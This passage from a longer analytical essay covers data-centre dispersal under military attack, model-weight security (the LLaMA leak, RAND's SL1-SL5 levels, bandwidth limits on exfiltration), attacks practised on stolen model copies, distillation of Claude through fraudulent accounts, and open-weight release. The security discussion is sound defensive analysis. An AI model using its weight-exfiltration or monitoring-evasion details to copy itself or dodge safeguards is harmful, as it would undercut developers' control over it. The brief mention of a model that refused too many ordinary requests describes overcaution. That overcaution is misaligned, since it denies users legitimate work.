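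Some customers may not have been free to move their data. Laws and contracts sometimes require an organisation to keep certain data in its own country, and AWS advised customers to consider such requirements when choosing a new region. These rules can protect citizens' privacy, but they can also keep the only copy of their records in a place under attack.

### Why neighbouring sites fail together

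The figure of 0.01 percent holds only if the sites fail independently, and sites that face the same enemy do not. On 2 March, AWS began investigating the second UAE zone and the first Bahrain zone about three minutes apart, although the two countries' capitals are more than 400 kilometres apart. Those are the times of AWS's notices, not of the strikes, but the two events were plainly connected.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of war. If war breaks out, each site has a 50 percent chance of being destroyed, and otherwise all are safe. Each site's overall chance of destruction is then still 10 percent.

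| | One site | Four independent sites | Four sites in the same war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing every copy of the weights | 10% | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Chance of losing at least half the computers | 10% | about 5% | about 14% |
| Average share of computers lost | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The shared danger makes the company 125 times as likely to lose every copy as it would be if the sites were independent. In this example, having four sites instead of one makes the company much less likely to lose all its computers but more likely to lose at least half of them.

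An electricity grid can link sites in the same way. In April 2025 a grid failure cut power across mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds. Data centres have backup generators, but these need fuel, and in the UAE firefighters had to switch them off. Sites in one region may also depend on the same water supply or undersea cables.

Owners should therefore check which risks two sites share before relying on one to back up the other. Three buildings 50 kilometres apart protect well against a fire, but during a war the second site has to be somewhere the enemy is unlikely to strike. AWS recommended this on 2 March, when it told customers to restore their systems in other regions, "ideally in Europe".

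### What an attacker with few missiles can destroy

So far the chance of losing each site has stayed the same however many sites there are. That is reasonable for fires but not always for attacks, because an attacker may run short of weapons. Here dispersal can reduce the average loss as well. Suppose an attacker has eight missiles, shares them equally among the sites, and destroys an ordinary site with 50 percent of the missiles and a hardened site with 25 percent. The average share of computing capacity lost is then:

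| Number of sites | Ordinary buildings | Hardened buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 4 | 75% | 44% |
| 8 | 50% | 25% |

Against eight missiles, neither hardening nor dispersal does much for a single site unless the hardening is very good, but together they save three-quarters of the capacity. It therefore made sense for RAND to compare whole systems of bases and not just judge shelters and dispersal separately.

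The example assumes that the attacker has only eight missiles, which favours the defender. Attack drones can cost as little as tens of thousands of dollars each, while a large AI data centre costs billions. Building a few more sites will not exhaust the supply of an enemy who can keep buying drones.

### Why AI companies build very large sites

Companies put so many AI chips in one place partly because they then need only one large power connection, one cooling system and one team of specialists. Chips that train a model together also have to exchange results constantly, which is easiest over short cables.

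If two sites train the trillion-parameter model together and exchange a full set of updates after each step, they must send two terabytes each way. A terabit-per-second link, with a hundred times the capacity of the one above, would take 16 seconds for each exchange. Developers can reduce the delay by compressing the updates, exchanging them less often, or computing while the data travel. Training across several sites is possible, but it requires better links and more engineering. KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA* makes the same objection to dispersal in the Gulf, where separate sites would need more high-speed links and could be harder to use as one supercomputer.

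Answering users' questions is much easier to disperse. Each instance of a model runs on a fairly small group of chips, and instances in different cities don't need to exchange anything while they work. A company that lost a site could send its users' questions to its other sites if they had spare capacity. So a company might reasonably train its models at one huge site and serve users from many smaller ones.

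The UAE had planned one of the largest AI sites outside the United States, a 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project, and its American partners include OpenAI and Oracle. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that costs $30 billion. At that price per gigawatt, a backup campus of the same size would cost $150 billion. If the UAE instead built five separate one-gigawatt sites, a sixth would cost $30 billion and could replace any one of them.

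### The UAE's plan to spread its campus

The UAE now seems to be moving in this direction. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported on 11 September, on the word of six unnamed people, that officials were revising the project. Four of them said that it would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are also considering:

- putting some of the buildings underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and north-east
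- blast-resistant concrete, with additional backup power and cooling
- interceptors against drones and missiles, and equipment to jam them.

These plans may still change. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Reuters could not find out how close the officials were to a decision, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

The first phase will probably stay where it is, with some added protection. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been targeted by Iran during the war. The base's air defences may help protect a data centre there, but being close to a target also puts it at risk.

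Dispersing the other four gigawatts would make them more expensive to protect. If the whole campus were a square, its fence would be about 20 kilometres long. Five square sites with the same total area would need about 46 kilometres of fence. Each round-the-clock guard post takes about five people, and each site needs its own gates, technicians and spare parts. AP notes that the guards, fences and cameras at AWS's data centres are meant to stop intruders, not missiles, but the owner still has to pay for them at each site.

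Air defences are probably the most serious difficulty. Interceptors are expensive and protect a limited area, so a country with enough for one campus may not have enough for five. If it divides them, each site is easier to hit than the single campus would have been, which could cancel much of the benefit of dispersal. Underground buildings avoid this problem because the rock protects them even without interceptors nearby. But they still need power lines, cooling equipment and cables on the surface, and at AWS the loss of power was enough to take a whole zone out of service.

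On balance the revised plan looks better than the original, particularly for serving users. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that the first gigawatt alone could connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the most advanced AI models, and that kind of work suits a network of smaller sites. But all the sites would be within range of the same enemy, so the UAE would also need an agreement to use computers in a distant country during a war. It may be reluctant to rely on such an agreement, since part of the reason for building the campus was to have the computers at home. Wohlstetter made a similar concession in *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, where he called exposed bomber bases "indispensable" because they had military, political and economic uses besides supporting the bombers.

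## Guarding model weights: why a copy that gets out cannot be recalled

A backup in a distant vault protects a model's weights from fire and war, but it also gives thieves another copy to steal. An owner can rebuild a ruined data centre but can't make other people give up leaked weights, as Meta found in 2023.

On 24 February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved them case by case. On 3 March someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also share it with others, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Meta did not deny the leak, which Vice's *Facebook's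 Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described as the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

Meta then asked websites to remove the copies. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to take down the ones hosted there, and Hugging Face did so. On 20 March it complained to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a program called llama-dl that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. GitHub removed the program the next day, but other users had already duplicated it. In its notice, Meta (2023) said it believed all or most of these duplicates also infringed its rights. The requests probably made the weights harder for casual users to find, but they did not remove the copies on private computers.

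In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Meta how many researchers it had approved to use LLaMA and how it had vetted them. Their letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), calls the model's protections "seemingly minimal". They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers instead of sending them the file. Meta could then have cut off their access, just as Anthropic could shut out the outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model, in 2026.

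In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says the leak left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". Most of the public had no easy way to use it, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it. The senators complained that LLaMA would write a letter for someone pretending to be a son who needs money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Still, the leak probably did little lasting damage, since LLaMA's abilities were modest by later standards and Meta let anyone download its successor, Llama 2, in July. Meta was fortunate, because it could have done no more about the leak of a dangerous model.

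### Why an owner may not notice a theft

In September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected to Japan in a MiG-25 fighter. The Soviet Union knew at once that the aircraft was gone. About two months later it got the aircraft back in crates, after Japanese and American specialists had taken it apart.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner's service runs as before and its customers notice nothing. The owner may discover the theft from its access logs, or when the model turns up in public, or never. Even if the police seize the thief's copy, nobody can be sure that it was the only one.

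*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The models were LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral. Both leaks are known because the weights appeared online, and a government that stole a model for its own use would avoid publishing it. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The short list of known leaks is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen other models.

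A thief avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At that price, a thief with suitable chips could produce a million words for about $7. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but this is more widely known and harder to keep secret than the weights.

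### How each extra copy adds to the risk

If a thief has a chance p of getting the weights from any one site, and the sites are independent, the chance that at least one copy escapes from n sites is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 10 percent and four sites, that is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. The same four copies make it very unlikely that fire or bombs will destroy every one, so the two risks pull in opposite directions. If each site also has a 10 percent chance of destruction, the figures are:

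| Number of copies | All destroyed | At least one stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 34% |

The second copy reduces the chance of losing the model by nine percentage points and raises the chance of theft by the same amount. The third reduces the chance of loss by less than one point and raises the chance of theft by about eight. If loss and theft are equally bad, one copy is as good as two, and three are worse. Even if losing the model is ten times as bad as having it stolen, three copies are only slightly better than two.

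The sites will not be fully independent. If they all run the same software and employ the same contractors, a thief who can rob one may be able to rob them all. In the extreme case, where a thief can rob either every site or none, the chance of theft stays at 10 percent however many sites there are. Shared weaknesses therefore reduce the risk that extra copies add, although they also make dispersal less useful against destruction. For four equally secure sites, the chance of theft is between 10 and 34 percent.

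A backup can also be much safer than a copy in daily use. The owner can encrypt it, keep it in a vault with no network link, and store the key elsewhere, and it will be just as useful after a fire. If the chance of theft is 10 percent at the main site and 1 percent at the vault, the chance of losing at least one copy to theft is about 11 percent, compared with 19 percent if both sites had a 10 percent risk.

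The computers that answer users' questions can't keep the weights locked away like this, because they use them constantly. An operator that serves users from many small sites, as the UAE may do, has many copies in use, each with its own staff and locks. Spreading the copies out makes the service harder to destroy with missiles, but it gives thieves more places to steal the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

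RAND based its advice on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 ways someone might get at a model's weights, and the experts judged which attackers could use each one. RAND used these judgements to develop five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

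| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, a record of access, encryption where possible |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
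| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve users |

A defence that stops most attacks can still fail, because attackers can try again. If it stops 95 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND therefore asks for several independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer let through one attack in ten, two layers would let through one in 100 and four would let through one in 10,000. Multiplying the rates this way is as optimistic here as it is for AI models, because a dishonest administrator may be able to get past several layers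 at once.

Much of RAND's advice is to keep few copies of the weights and limit how people can use them. An owner should keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems, because it can't guard a copy it has forgotten about. People should work with the model through an interface that allows only what their job requires. For example, a researcher testing how a model answers medical questions needs to send questions and receive answers, but doesn't need to read the file containing the weights.

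The experts agreed about the lower security levels but much less about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to give no more than a few dozen people authorised access to the weights, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or impractical. If each person with access has a one in a thousand chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of a theft that year is 63 percent with 1,000 people and about 2 percent with 20. RAND hoped that good interfaces would ease the disagreement, since a company can let thousands of employees use a model without letting them copy it.

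RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. To reach it, companies would need equipment that didn't exist, several years to prepare, and probably help from the government's security services. They would also have to accept slower research.

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached. AI companies have published safety policies that require stronger security for more dangerous models, but a company can't describe its defences in full without helping attackers. RAND's levels are also a guide for security teams, not a standard that auditors can certify. In a follow-up for RAND, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the levels to the technical know-how behind the models. They thought most leading developers might already be taking the measures that the lower levels require. That is an impression of the industry,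 and even if confirmed it would be only modestly reassuring, because SL2 does not cover disloyal employees, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

Model weights are large files, so an owner can make them slower to steal by limiting the speed of the connection. The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so it takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A fast link that lets an owner send a backup abroad in half an hour would let a thief send the weights just as quickly.

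A limit of this kind can leave room for honest use, because answers are tiny compared with the model that produces them. One megabit per second is enough to send roughly 20,000 words of plain English each second, which would serve 1,000 users at once if each received 20 words a second.

A million simultaneous users of a text service would need a gigabit per second, which is enough to send out a terabyte in a little over two hours. Pictures and video need far more capacity. This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about bandwidth limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate users, and others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The first group seems to be right about a model that a few hundred researchers are testing before release. A popular service would have to divide its users among many separately limited groups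 of machines, each with a copy of the weights.

The limit also protects small models less. The largest LLaMA model, at 130 gigabytes, would take 12 days to copy out at 1 megabit per second. And the delay is useful only if someone is watching the traffic, since an undetected thief can wait three months. RAND's strictest level also controls what people may carry out of the room, because a network limit doesn't stop someone from leaving with a disk.

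### What an attacker can learn from a captured copy

A stolen model endangers people who use other copies of it. Lohn says he could easily make a classifier mistake Healy Hall for a triceratops because he had an exact copy of the classifier. He compares this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage that fools similar drones. An enemy could show the captured drone one pattern after another in a hangar and keep the ones it failed to recognise. Every drone with the same model would probably miss them too.

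An attacker who has to practise on a hosted model is much worse off than one with a private copy. Suppose a trick works once in 100,000 attempts, and the company closes an account after 100 suspicious requests. One account then gives the attacker a 0.1 percent chance of finding the trick, and opening more accounts increases the risk of discovery. With a private copy, the attacker can make a million attempts and is almost certain to succeed. The company sees none of those attempts, so it first learns of the trick when the attacker uses it on somebody's coding agent.

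An attacker does not always need the exact model. According to Lohn, a picture doctored to fool one image classifier has a good chance of fooling others. But without the target model, it is harder to choose which error the target will make. This is a serious obstacle for someone who wants a face-recognition system to mistake one particular person for another, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a tank to go unrecognised.

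The Soviet Union later fitted its remaining MiG-25s with a different radar. The owner of a stolen model can likewise retrain its own copy or add new filters, although this is slow and imperfect. But the Soviet Union knew which aircraft it had lost, while an owner who hasn't noticed the theft has no reason to change anything.

### Imitating a model through its answers

Even perfect security for the weights doesn't protect everything of value in a model, because a company that sells access has to let customers see the model's answers. Another developer can collect many questions and answers and train its own model to respond in the same way, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

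In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A busy programmer might send that many in a month or two. A cap on each account's use, one of the measures in RAND's SL3, would therefore have done little to stop this unless Anthropic had set it low enough to restrict ordinary customers too.

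OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies, including those three and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly adds that American developers have also been widely criticized for training their models on other people's data without permission.

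These figures count the companies' exchanges and don't measure how much their models gained. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3. That is far too little to train a language model from scratch, so the imitator still needs its own data, chips and engineers. But it could be plenty to teach an existing model a particular skill, such as working through a programming problem step by step. When Anthropic compared them in June, one of Moonshot's Kimi models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If Anthropic's accusation is right, some of Kimi's skill may have come from Claude.

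A model trained to imitate another may not pick up the original's caution. A developer that collects Claude's answers about programming learns little about which requests Claude would refuse, and would have to build its own safeguards. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for objecting to such imitation, though it also has a commercial reason.

By October, Anthropic was reporting early evidence suggesting that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The difference is important. An aggregator's summary, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), attributes 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba. If that number is correct, a 90 percent cut would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic reported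 for all three companies in February, while a 99 percent cut would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic can also count only the harvesting it detects, and Tom's Hardware notes that imitators have bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, which are hard for a developer to trace.

Guarding the file doesn't protect know-how either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Unlike weights, these methods also exist in documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and an employee can give one away in a conversation at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, so that few people know a complete method. This slows research, because people who aren't allowed to discuss their work can't help one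 another with it.

### Releasing the weights on purpose

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND points out that guarding any particular copy then has no value, so the developer has to weigh the risks before publishing.

Supporters of open release argue that outsiders need their own copy of a model to examine it properly. With a copy, they can look inside the model, retrain it and test it as often as they like, which a hosted service does not allow. Hawley and Blumenthal, though otherwise very critical of Meta, accepted that a larger community may find flaws and fixes that the developer missed. They also worried that a few large companies would dominate AI if all strong models stayed closed. Fortune (2023) reported that some advocates hoped the LLaMA leak would press developers to establish safeguards.

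Open weights also make users less dependent on a supplier. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers had to wait or switch to another supplier. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it whatever happens to the developer, and its documents stay on those computers. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model during the July attack because an American one refused too many of its requests. These advantages are substantial, especially for a hospital or a government that can't let a foreign company see its data or turn off its tools.

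Critics of open models object mainly that a developer can't withdraw a model once it is released. If researchers find a serious flaw a year later, the developer can publish a corrected version and careful users will install it, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. Scrutiny of an open model therefore does much more to protect its users than to protect the people they might use it against. Even careful users are still exposed, because any attacker can practise on an exact copy of the model.

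Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the objection in his newsletter just after the LLaMA leak. CyberScoop quotes him as writing that nobody fully knows what these models can do, so each widely distributed model creates another chance of "someone discovering a genuinely dangerous feature". Anthropic sells access to closed models and so has an interest in the question, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

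The objection is mostly about timing, since a developer can publish a hosted model later but can't withdraw a published one. Suppose an open model would bring benefits worth 1 a year for five years, and has a 10 percent chance of containing a dangerous ability that would do damage worth 60. Releasing it immediately is worth 5 − 6 = −1. The developer could instead host it for a year, which is worth 0.5 because fewer people benefit, and then release it unless someone has found the danger. If a year of hosted use reveals the danger half the time, and the developer can prevent serious harm during that year, waiting is worth

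0.5 + 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 60 = 1.3.

Waiting is better here because the developer may learn something while it can still act on it. But if criminals can already get the same ability from another open model, the release adds no damage, and publishing immediately is worth 5, compared with 4.5 after a year's wait. Much of the disagreement about open weights is over whether a release adds danger, which depends on the model. A developer whose model is no more capable than those already available can reasonably say that it adds little. The first developer to publish an open model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos couldn't say this, but its release would let every later developer use it as an excuse.
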